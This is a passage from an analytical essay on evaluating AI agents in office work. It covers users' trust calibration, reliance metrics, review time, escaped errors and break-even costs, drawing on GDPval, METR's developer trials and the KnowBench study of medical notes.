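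Records of behavior show what people do when something is at stake, but not why. In the SAS survey, the most common reason respondents gave for overriding an AI system's decision was that the system hadn't explained well enough how it reached the decision. They gave this reason more than twice as often as they said the output was wrong. A manager who overrides a decision for this reason may well think the decision was correct, but can't defend it to anyone else.

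### Automatic approval in Claude Code

In Anthropic's records, new users of Claude Code turn on full automatic approval in roughly 20% of sessions. Experienced users do so about twice as often, and they also interrupt more. Anthropic thinks the gradual rise in automatic approval suggests "a steady accumulation of trust", and Digital Watch's headline, *AI agent autonomy rises as users gain trust in Anthropic’s Claude Code*, states this as a fact.

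Anthropic cautions that some of the rise may come from people changing the default settings to suit themselves as they get to know the product. The Decoder lists more ambitious tasks and continuing product improvements as other possible causes of the growing autonomy. Anthropic also notes that Claude Code is only one product.

Users who reach 750 sessions are also unusual. The data on automatic approval cover only users who signed up after 19 September 2025, and Anthropic published the study in February 2026, so reaching 750 sessions required about five a day. People who disliked handing work to an agent had probably quit long before then. Suppose half of new users approve automatically in 5% of their sessions and the other half in 35%, which averages 20%. If only the second group stays, the average rises to 35% even though nobody's behavior has changed. Anthropic's figures could reflect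 both users leaving and users changing their habits.

Some of the rise in interruptions could also come from the approval setting itself. A user who is asked to approve each action can stop the agent by refusing one. When actions are approved automatically, the user can only stop the agent by interrupting it.

Even if individual users approve more automatically over time, the cause may be learning or complacency. A user who has learned where the agent makes mistakes can let it edit files that are easy to restore and watch closely when it touches a database. A complacent user has grown tired of clicking "approve". Both users can have the same approval and interruption rates.

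Suppose the agent takes 100 turns, 10 of which go wrong, and two users each interrupt it 9 times. The user who has learned stops eight wrong turns and one correct one. The complacent user interrupts more or less at random, so stops about one wrong turn and eight correct ones. Both interrupt 9% of turns, but the first lets two errors through and the second lets through about nine. To tell them apart, Anthropic would need to know which turns were wrong. It could look at how much of the agent's work users later undo, but they undo only the errors they notice.

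### Calibration, resolution and specificity

Besides calibration, Lee and See describe two other properties of well-placed trust, which help with an agent that does many kinds of work.

Resolution is how precisely a person's trust reflects differences in the machine's ability. Suppose an agent gets 98% of revenue figures right and 70% of profit margins. A user who expects 85% for revenue and 83% for margins has noticed that the agent is worse at margins, but thinks the gap is two points when it is 28. This user will check the revenue figures too much and the margins too little.

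Specificity is the degree to which a user's trust varies between parts of the agent and over time. A user whose trust is not very specific has one opinion of the agent and applies it to everything it does. A user with more specific trust may trust the agent's arithmetic but not its choice of sources, and may trust it less in the week after an update.

Lee and See also write that trust can be based on a machine's performance, the process by which it works or the purpose its designers had. This may explain some of the differences between users. An accountant who has compared 200 of an agent's figures with the originals bases their trust on performance. An executive who has seen a demonstration and met the vendor mostly knows about process and purpose. Some participants in the Magentic-UI studies also judged process when they accepted a wrong answer because the agent's steps looked reasonable.

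### Taking good advice and refusing bad advice

Someone with perfectly calibrated trust can still accept wrong outputs and reject right ones, so researchers have separate measures for that.

Schemmer, Kühl and colleagues, in *Appropriate Reliance on AI Advice* (2023), have people answer a question alone, then see an AI system's advice and give a final answer. They calculate two rates:

relative AI reliance = times the person took right advice after a wrong first answer / all cases with a wrong first answer and right advice

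relative self-reliance = times the person kept a right answer against wrong advice / all cases with a right first answer and wrong advice

Two rates are necessary because a user who always takes the AI's advice scores 100% on AI reliance and 0% on self-reliance, and a user who never takes it scores the reverse.

*A Decision Theoretic Framework for Measuring AI Reliance* (Guo, Wu and colleagues, 2024) compares a user's performance with that of a perfectly rational person who has the same information, and splits the user's shortfall into two losses. One comes from accepting the AI's advice too often or too rarely, and the other from accepting it in the wrong cases because the user can't tell good advice from bad.

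Suppose Anna and Ben each answer 100 yes-or-no questions about company filings, such as whether a profit margin rose, and then see an agent's answers. Each of them disagrees with the agent on 40 questions. The agent links to the filing in 30 of these cases and is right in 27 of them. It is right in only three of the 10 cases without a link, which makes 30 right answers out of 40. A rational person who knew this would accept the answers with links and reject the others, and so be right in 34 of the 40 cases (27 with links and 7 without).

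| In the 40 disagreements | Anna | Ben |
|---|---|---|
| Took the agent's answer | 20 times | 30 times |
| Relative AI reliance | 18 of 30 (60%) | 23 of 30 (77%) |
| Relative self-reliance | 8 of 10 (80%) | 3 of 10 (30%) |
| Right in the end | 26 | 26 |
| Best possible result with that many acceptances | 26 | 34 |
| Loss from accepting too often or too rarely | 8 | 0 |
| Loss from accepting in the wrong cases | 0 | 8 |

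Anna accepts only answers with links, but she rejects ten of those too. Ben accepts as often as he should but ignores the links. Their final scores are equal, and both would have done better by always accepting the agent's answer, which is right 30 times. Showing Anna the agent's record should help her, because she accepts too few answers. It wouldn't help Ben, who needs to learn what the links mean.

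Schemmer and colleagues' rates show that Anna and Ben behave differently, but not how well either could have done. Even the rational person in this example scores only 90% on AI reliance and 70% on self-reliance, because some wrong answers come with links and some right ones don't. Accepting a linked answer is sensible even when it turns out to be wrong. On the other hand, Guo and colleagues' method requires the researcher to know how often the agent is right given each piece of information the user has, which is easy in an invented example but much harder in an office.

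Both methods work better for an AI system that gives advice than for an agent that does the work. An analyst who asks an agent for a brief hasn't already written one, so there is no first answer to compare with the agent's. Researchers can still record whether the analyst accepts each draft and have auditors check which drafts were right. They can then split the losses as before, with "send the draft back" in place of "keep my own answer".

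### Why average trust misleads

Suppose an agent is right 90% of the time on a certain kind of task. Half of its users believe it is right 99% of the time, and the other half believe it is right 81% of the time. Every user is off by 9 points, but their average trust is 90%, so a survey that reported only the average would make them look perfectly calibrated.

The users' estimates of the error rate are correct on average, but the over-trusting half expect one error in 100 results when there are ten, and the under-trusting half expect 19. These misjudgments still do harm, mostly to the over-trusting users. With the figures from Lijo's earlier example, they lose about 33 minutes per draft, while the under-trusting users lose less than one.

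A single user's errors in trust can also cancel out. For example, a user may trust an agent too little on revenue figures and too much on margins but still judge its overall record correctly.

Averaging the size of the errors without their direction is better, since it gives 9 points for the two halves together instead of zero. But it doesn't tell anyone what to do. The users who believe 99% should check more, and the users who believe 81% should check less. Error in trust therefore has to be measured for each user and each kind of task, and keep its sign:

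error in trust = user's stated probability of success − agent's observed success rate

A positive error means over-trust and a negative error means under-trust. The errors for the two halves of the group are +9 and −9 points.

Observed success rates are uncertain when they come from only a few results. If auditors find that 18 of one user's 20 drafts were right, the agent's true success rate for that user could be anywhere from about 68% to 99%, so the auditors couldn't confidently say that a user who believes it is 81% is wrong. Combining drafts from many users who do the same kind of task narrows the range, but it hides that some users write better instructions and get better work from the agent.

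## Measures that count checking time and missed errors

A user who over-trusts an agent by 9 points may lose half an hour or almost nothing on each draft. The loss depends on how long the user spends checking and how much harm the missed errors do. Completion rates and trust scores include neither factor, but some newer measures include at least one.

### Time saved and extra escaped errors

Lijo proposes two measurements that belong together. An evaluator decides at random which tasks people may use the agent for, and times each task from the moment someone receives it until they hand over the result. Auditors then check all the finished work blind. The evaluator reports

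share of time saved = 1 − (average time with the agent / average time without it)

extra escaped errors = share of assisted results with an error − share of unaided results with an error

Suppose a task takes 60 minutes by hand and 42 with the agent, including checks and repairs. Auditors find an error in 5% of the assisted results and 2% of those done by hand. Using the agent saves 18 minutes per task, or 30%, but leaves three more results with errors per 100 tasks. The difference in errors can be negative if the agent catches mistakes that people would have made on their own.

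An agent that saves time without adding errors is an easy choice, and so is one that wastes time and adds them. In this example the buyer has to weigh minutes against errors. Lijo doesn't want to set the exchange rate, because a wrong figure in a board memo matters more than a wrong colour on a slide. He reports the price at which the decision changes:

break-even error cost = minutes saved per task / extra escaped errors per task

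The ratio here is 18/0.03, or 600 minutes, so the agent is worth using only if an escaped error takes less than ten hours, on average, to deal with later. Health economists use the same kind of ratio to decide whether a treatment is worth its price.

Lijo applies it to the experiment in which GPT-4 made consultants less accurate. Consultants without GPT-4 took 37.7 minutes on average. Those with only GPT-4 took 30.9 minutes but gave 13.9 more wrong answers per 100, and those who also had the introduction to prompting took 26.2 minutes but gave 24.5 more than the consultants without GPT-4. The break-even times are about 49 and 47 minutes per extra wrong answer. Using GPT-4 therefore saved time overall only if catching and undoing a wrong answer took less than about 48 minutes, while the whole task took about 38 minutes without it. Lijo doubts that many clients would agree to that.

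The rule is reversed for an agent that is slower but makes fewer errors, which is worth using only if errors cost more than the break-even. Lijo cites a trial by Goh and colleagues in which physicians with GPT-4 took about two minutes longer per case and scored 6.5% higher for their reasoning. The extra time may well be worthwhile, but Lijo can't compute a break-even cost from this result because a reasoning score isn't a count of errors.

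The break-even cost can look more exact than it is. If auditors find errors in 10 of 200 assisted results and 4 of 200 unaided ones, the difference is three points, with a margin of error of about 3.6 points. Even if the 18 minutes are exact, the break-even cost could be as low as about 270 minutes, or the agent might add no errors. Missed errors also make the agent look better than it is. If auditors find only 80% of the errors in both groups, the true difference is 3.75 per 100 and the break-even cost is 480 minutes. The ratio also treats every error as an average one, so an evaluator who expects a few very serious errors among many trivial ones should count the two separately.

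### GDPval and the hundredfold speedup

GDPval is OpenAI's benchmark of office work in 44 occupations, with tasks such as writing a legal brief or a nursing care plan. Professionals with an average of 14 years' experience wrote the tasks based on their own work. Other professionals compare a model's result with a human's without being told which is which.

OpenAI's announcement of the benchmark, *Measuring the performance of our models on real-world tasks* (2025), claims that the best models can do these tasks "roughly 100x faster and 100x cheaper than industry experts". It adds that these figures count only the model's running time and price, and leave out the human oversight and repeated attempts that real use requires.

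The research paper includes some of that work. Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues (2025), in *GDPval*, imagine an expert who asks a model for a draft, reviews it, and does the whole task by hand if the draft isn't good enough. The expected time is

*M* + *R* + (1 − *w*)*H*

where *M* is the model's time, *R* the review time, *H* the time the task takes by hand, and *w* the share of drafts that graders rated better than the human's work. On the 220 tasks that OpenAI made public, *H* averages 404 minutes and *R* averages 109. GPT-5 takes about 4.5 minutes and has a *w* of 39%. The total is 4.5 + 109 + 0.61 × 404, or 360 minutes, so the expert works 1.12 times as fast as without the model.

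The expert could instead keep asking for new drafts until one is good enough. This takes 1/*w* attempts on average, and the expert reviews each one, so the average total time is (*M* + *R*)/*w*. For GPT-5 that is 291 minutes, a speedup of 1.39.

| Model | Drafts rated better than the human's | Speedup, model time only | With review, one try | With review, repeated tries |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 12.5% | 327 | 0.87 | 0.46 |
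| o4-mini | 29.1% | 186 | 1.02 | 1.06 |
| o3 | 35.2% | 161 | 1.08 | 1.28 |
| GPT-5 | 39.0% | 90 | 1.12 | 1.39 |

GPT-4o has the largest speedup when only model time is counted, but the smallest once expert review is included. By this formula, an expert who uses it takes longer than one who works alone, and retrying takes even longer because each bad draft leads to another review. A model saves time only if *w* is above (*M* + *R*)/*H*, which is about 28% here, and o4-mini is just above that threshold.

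Even if every draft were good enough, the expert would still spend 109 minutes reviewing each one. Lijo points out that this limits the speedup to 404/(4.5 + 109), or 3.6. A model that answered instantly would raise the limit only to 3.7. To work ten times as fast, the expert would have to cut the wait and the review to a combined 40 minutes.

### What the GDPval formula leaves out

The 1.12 speedup is probably too low for GPT-5, because the formula assumes the expert redoes every draft that graders didn't prefer to the human's. Another group of experts rated about 29% of GPT-5's losing drafts bad or catastrophic. They thought 23% were better than the human's work, and most of the rest were acceptable but weaker. If the expert redid only the bad and catastrophic drafts, the total time would fall to about 185 minutes and the speedup would be about 2.2. Patwardhan and colleagues also note that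 a person who tries again will usually improve the prompt and review faster, so later attempts should go better than the formula assumes.

The formula doesn't include time for reviewing the expert's own work either. If a supervisor spent 109 minutes reviewing every result, including those the expert wrote by hand, GPT-5's speedup with one try would be about 1.2.

The formula also omits the time spent writing instructions, which favors the model. GDPval's prompts give the full context of each task, and GPT-5 did worse when the researchers cut the prompts to 42% of their length. An expert would have to spend time writing the longer prompt or accept more bad drafts.

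The formula also assumes that the reviewer always recognises a bad draft. About 3% of GPT-5's losing drafts, or at most two in every 100 drafts overall, were catastrophic, such as a wrong diagnosis or advice to commit fraud. If reviewers missed half of these, and experts working alone never made such a mistake, the 44 minutes saved per task would be lost if each missed error took more than about 80 hours to put right. That is two weeks of work, and a wrong diagnosis could easily take longer. Nobody measured how many bad drafts got past review, so the actual break-even time can't be calculated from GDPval.

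The 109 minutes are a proxy for the time a real review would take. The figure comes from the software that graders used. Graders had to read an unfamiliar request and its reference files, then rank at least two results. A person who set the task would already know the request and might be quicker. But a grader can rank two reports without finding every error in them, so a review that someone has to sign might take longer.

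The time the tasks take by hand is also uncertain. Experts estimated it for their own tasks, and other reviewers corrected obvious mistakes. The paper uses an average of 404 minutes in the formula, but its summary of the same 220 tasks gives an average of 9.49 hours (569 minutes). With 569 minutes, GPT-5's speedup with one try would be 1.24 and the limit would be about 5. None of these corrections brings the speedup close to 100.

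### Newer scores and the old review time

Models now do much better on GDPval. OpenAI's *Introducing GPT‑5.5* (April 2026) reports scores of 84.9% for GPT-5.5, 83.0% for GPT-5.4, 80.3% for Claude Opus 4.7 and 67.3% for Gemini 3.1 Pro. The results tables in OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra*, the launch page for its September 2026 model, don't include GDPval.

The 84.9% counts ties as well as wins, so it is not directly comparable with GPT-5's 39%. Counting ties makes sense for this purpose, since nobody needs to redo a draft that is as good as their own work. If 84.9% of drafts are usable and the other times haven't changed, the speedup with one try is about 2.3.

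But OpenAI gave no new review time with the GPT-5.5 score, so the 2.3 figure combines a 2026 score with a 2025 review time. Review may have become quicker if newer drafts are easier to follow, or slower if the remaining mistakes are harder to see. Most of the possible gain now depends on review time. Raising the score from 84.9% to 100% would save the expert another 61 minutes per task, while halving the review time would save 55 minutes and also raise the limit.

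### METR's trial with developers

GDPval's speedups come from a formula, whereas METR timed people at work in a trial (Becker et al., 2025). Sixteen experienced open-source developers worked on 246 issues, and METR randomly chose the issues on which they could use AI. The developers took 19% longer on issues where they could use the AI tools of early 2025.

The developers believed that AI had made them roughly 20% faster, an estimate that was about 40 points too high, according to Lijo. This is a good reason to be careful with surveys in which workers report saving hours each week.

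Lijo reanalysed METR's public data and reproduced the 19% increase in task time, but found that the figure depends on the kind of average used. METR's method gives the typical percentage change per issue. A manager might prefer the change in total hours, which gives long tasks more weight. For example, if a 10-minute task takes 15 minutes with AI and a 100-minute task takes 80, the typical change (the geometric mean of the two ratios) is an increase of about 10%, but the total falls from 110 minutes to 95. In METR's data both measures show an increase, of 19% per issue and 24% in total hours.

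Both figures include an adjustment for a chance imbalance. Before the developers knew whether they could use AI on an issue, they forecast how long it would take. These forecasts averaged 116 minutes for issues where AI was allowed and 106 minutes for the rest. Without the adjustment, the increase in total hours is 34%.

The trial had only 16 developers, so METR's 95% interval for the 19% slowdown is wide, from 2% to 39%. Lijo used a method designed for small groups, and his interval just includes zero. The trial is decent evidence against a large speedup in this setting, but weaker evidence that AI slowed these developers down.

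The average slowdown of 19% also doesn't show how often AI helped. Each issue was done only once, either with AI or without, so nobody knows how long it would have taken the other way. Lijo calculates that AI could have helped on between 3% and 82% of the issues. The same average could come from a small loss on nearly every issue, or from a gain on most issues and very large losses on the rest.

METR's trial had no blind audit of finished code. Its closest substitute was the time developers spent fixing their work after review, which averaged 14.9 minutes with AI and 9.7 without. The difference could be due to chance, and the measure leaves out errors that reviewers missed.

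In February 2026 METR described a follow-up with tools from late 2025. Nine developers returned from the first trial, and this time they were faster with AI, by 18% on METR's usual average and 25% in total hours. METR warns that selection affected the results. A trial like this will underestimate the benefit if developers who benefit most from AI refuse to work without it, or hold back the tasks where they want it most. Lijo draws no conclusion from such a small group. The tools have probably improved, but these nine developers' results can't show by how much.

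### Text that users keep

A company can't run a randomised trial on every product, and many already have a cheaper source of data, which is what users change before they accept a draft. Kang and Zhang (2026), in *KnowBench*, use this to measure AI systems that write medical notes. They work at Knowtex, which sells the system they measured. Their main metric is

effort reduction = generated text the clinician kept / all generated text

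Across more than a million signed notes in 13 specialties, clinicians kept 97.99% of the text. The share was lowest in primary care and psychology (96.8%) and highest in nephrology (98.9%). If formatting changes also count as edits, the overall share is at least 95.7%.

A clinician who reads every line and finds nothing wrong keeps 100% of the text, and so does one who signs without reading. Kang and Zhang acknowledge this and propose measuring active review time alongside the share of text kept, because a high share with almost no review time is a sign of rubber-stamping. But they don't report review time, so we can't tell from their 97.99% whether clinicians read the text before signing.

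Review time would help, but it wouldn't be enough, because a long review can be inattentive and a clinician who has just seen the patient may spot a wrong dose in seconds. Someone still has to audit a sample of signed notes. Knowtex says it does this continually, but it doesn't publish the results.

The share of kept text is also a weak measure of effort. Changing one digit in a dose barely affects the percentage, but the clinician may have spent five minutes looking up the right dose. The measure ignores additions, so a clinician who keeps everything and writes three missing paragraphs still scores 100%. An average of 98% could mean that clinicians change a few words in every note, or that they leave most notes alone and rewrite one in fifty. Kang and Zhang have figures that would distinguish these two cases but withheld them. They also warn that the system reuses text from earlier visits,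 which clinicians may leave in without reading.

The 97.99% figure measures how much clinicians rely on the system, and it would be even higher if they stopped checking. The system may still work well, since clinicians are liable for what they sign and few would accept notes full of obvious mistakes.

### Cost per correct output

*Cost-of-pass* (Erol et al., 2025) measures how much a correct result costs on average, in money rather than time, counting the failed attempts. In the simplest case, this is the price of one attempt divided by the success rate. If an attempt costs 50 cents and succeeds half the time, a correct result costs a dollar. The measure makes it easy to compare a cheap model that often fails with an expensive one that rarely does, or either with a human expert.

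Dividing the cost of an attempt by the success rate works when recognising a correct result costs nothing. Otherwise it can leave out nearly the whole cost. On GDPval, one GPT-5 draft costs about 76 cents, and 39% of drafts beat the human's, so a winning draft costs about $2. Patwardhan and colleagues put the average cost of a review at $86. If someone reviews every draft, a winning one costs about $222. That is still less than the $361 it costs to have an expert do the task, but counting reviews reduces the saving from over 99% to 38%.

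Lijo would report the model's price in a separate column, because the value of an hour differs between companies. The reviewer's time would still be counted with the other minutes.

### Three users of one agent

None of these measures includes the user's trust in the agent. Lijo's formula for checking can relate trust to time. The figures below are calculated from this formula rather than from observations of users.

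As in Lijo's earlier example, the agent gets 10% of its drafts wrong, and each missed error leads to 600 minutes of lost time. Three users each check for as long as would be best if their beliefs about the agent were true. One knows the true error rate, one believes it is 1%, and one believes that every draft is wrong.

| Believed error rate | Error in trust | Checking | Repairs | Escaped errors per 100 drafts | Later loss | Total per draft |
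|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% (correct) | 0 points | 12.3 min | 0.9 min | 0.85 | 5.1 min | 18.3 min |
| 1% | +9 points | 0.8 min | 0.2 min | 8.5 | 50.8 min | 51.8 min |
| 100% | −90 points | 23.9 min | 1.0 min | 0.08 | 0.5 min | 25.4 min |

Suppose that a brief takes 90 minutes to write by hand and 5 minutes to request from an agent. Counting only the time spent requesting and checking, the over-trusting user saves 84 minutes per brief, the user with the correct belief saves 72, and the distrustful user saves 60. Assuming that briefs written by hand contain no errors, subtracting the later losses from missed errors leaves savings of 33, 67 and 60 minutes, so the over-trusting user gains the least.

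The completion rate doesn't show this difference, because all three users have the same agent and so the same rate of 90%. The share of kept text would be misleading, because it would be highest for the over-trusting user, who repairs the fewest errors. The break-even cost does separate the users. Compared with the user who is right about the agent, the over-trusting user spends 12.3 fewer minutes per draft but lets through 7.6 more errors per 100 drafts. That would be worthwhile only if each extra error led to a loss of less than about 160 minutes.

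### A report an evaluator could publish

Lijo ends his essay with a checklist for claims about time saved. It includes measured times, blind audits, the break-even cost and the kind of average. Consistency and trust aren't on the list, but an evaluator could measure both in the same study.

| Measure | How to get it |
|---|---|
| Success | Independent graders judge the agent's drafts before any user touches them |
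| Consistency | The agent repeats a sample of the tasks several times |
| Checking time | Software records active review, apart from repairs |
| Detection rate | Share of drafts with a known or planted error in which the user found it |
| Escaped errors | Blind audit of finished work, with and without the agent |
| Error in trust | Users' stated chance of success minus the agent's observed success rate |
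| Net time saved | Time by hand minus the whole assisted time, with tasks assigned at random |

Results should be reported separately for each type of task and each group of users. In an invented example, some of the briefs described earlier need only copied figures, while others need calculated margins. Accountants know how often the agent gets each kind wrong, but sales staff expect 95% of either kind to be right. Both groups are equally good at finding errors, and Lijo's formula sets their checking times.

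| Task and users | Success | Consistency | Checking time | Detection rate | Escaped errors per 100 | Error in trust | Net time saved |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Copied figures, accountants | 98% | 0.95 | 4.3 min | 58% | 0.8 | 0 | 81 min |
| Copied figures, sales staff | 98% | 0.95 | 8.9 min | 83% | 0.3 | −3 | 76 min |
| Margins, accountants | 80% | 0.40 | 15.8 min | 96% | 0.8 | 0 | 67 min |
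| Margins, sales staff | 80% | 0.40 | 8.9 min | 83% | 3.4 | +15 | 74 min |

Sales staff trust the agent too much on margins, so they let through four times as many errors as accountants do (last row). Averaging over an equal number of both kinds of brief would hide this, because sales staff would save slightly more time per brief than accountants (75 minutes compared with 74) and their average error in trust would be only +6 points.

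The columns need to be read together. On copied figures, a longer check by accountants would not be worthwhile, even though they find only 58% of the errors and sales staff find 83%, because the agent makes so few mistakes there. The consistency of 0.40 is close to the lowest possible for an agent with 80% success, so the margin errors could turn up in almost any brief, and the company can't avoid them by keeping risky briefs away from the agent. Telling sales staff how often the agent gets margins wrong would help.

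The evaluator should also publish false alarms next to the detection rate. If a colleague does some of the checking, the same row should include the minutes the colleague spends on it.

### How many tasks it takes

Filling in such a table takes many tasks. Lijo estimates that METR's design, with 246 issues, could reliably detect only effects of about 25% or more. To detect a 10% change in time, METR would need about 1,350 issues and proportionately more developers. An evaluator who wanted that precision in each of four rows would need about 5,400 tasks. Tasks by the same person tend to resemble each other, so adding people helps more than giving the same few people more tasks.

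Most evaluators will have to report fewer rows, and they should choose them before looking at the results. Lijo shows why with 200 simulated tasks on which each attempt by an agent has an 80% chance of success. The agent attempts each task ten times, and an evaluator calls a task reliable if at least nine attempts succeed. By luck alone, about 38% of the tasks pass, and their measured success rate is 93%. An evaluator could publish that 93% in a row called "tasks the agent does reliably", although the agent is no better at those tasks than at the others. If the evaluator ran the selected tasks again, their success rate would fall to about 80%.

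Other people also need enough material to check the report. *Autonomous Research Agents* (Ding, Nannapaneni and colleagues, 2026) examined 24 systems that automate scientific research and found that 83% had released their code, but only 38% had released the random seeds or run records needed to reproduce a result. For the table above, it would be useful to release the drafts, final versions, times and auditors' verdicts, as far as confidentiality allows.

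### One score or a profile

A buyer choosing between ten agents may not want to read ten tables, and a single score is easy to compare. It is also harder to abuse in one way, because a vendor with seven measures can advertise the best one and omit the rest. Kang and Zhang listed six items that any claim about kept text should include, then published three of them in full and one in part. They disclosed this openly, which other vendors might not do.

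But a single score requires an assumption about how much time an escaped error wastes, and that assumption can change the ranking. In the margins rows above, if an escaped error wastes 60 minutes, sales staff save 72 minutes per brief after subtracting the later loss, compared with 67 for accountants. If it wastes 600 minutes, accountants save 62 minutes, compared with 54 for sales staff. The two groups are level at about 280 minutes. An evaluator who publishes one number has made that assumption for every reader, including readers whose errors waste far more or far less time.

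It is also easy to make mistakes when combining measures. Lijo's essay replaces a benchmark he proposed in April 2026, whose main score adjusted time saved for reliability. The score added the time for redoing failed drafts to times that already included the repairs. An agent that saved half of the working time but got 30% of its drafts wrong would have scored 20% instead of 50%. He found the mistake and withdrew the benchmark, but people who saw only the final score could not have noticed the mistake.

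A reasonable compromise is to publish the profile and let readers set how heavily errors count in their own work, which turns the profile into a single number. Adding trust and consistency to that number would count them twice, because they already affect it through the time users spend checking and the errors they miss. They are still worth publishing, because they help explain why a group's result is bad and what might improve it.

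A small company could start by measuring checking time and missed errors, which completion rates leave out, on one type of task. It could time the checks on 50 briefs and have someone audit the final versions blind. Even if the auditor finds no errors, the true rate of missed errors could be as high as 6%. That rate is acceptable for minor errors, such as the wrong colour on a slide, but not for errors in figures that go to the board.
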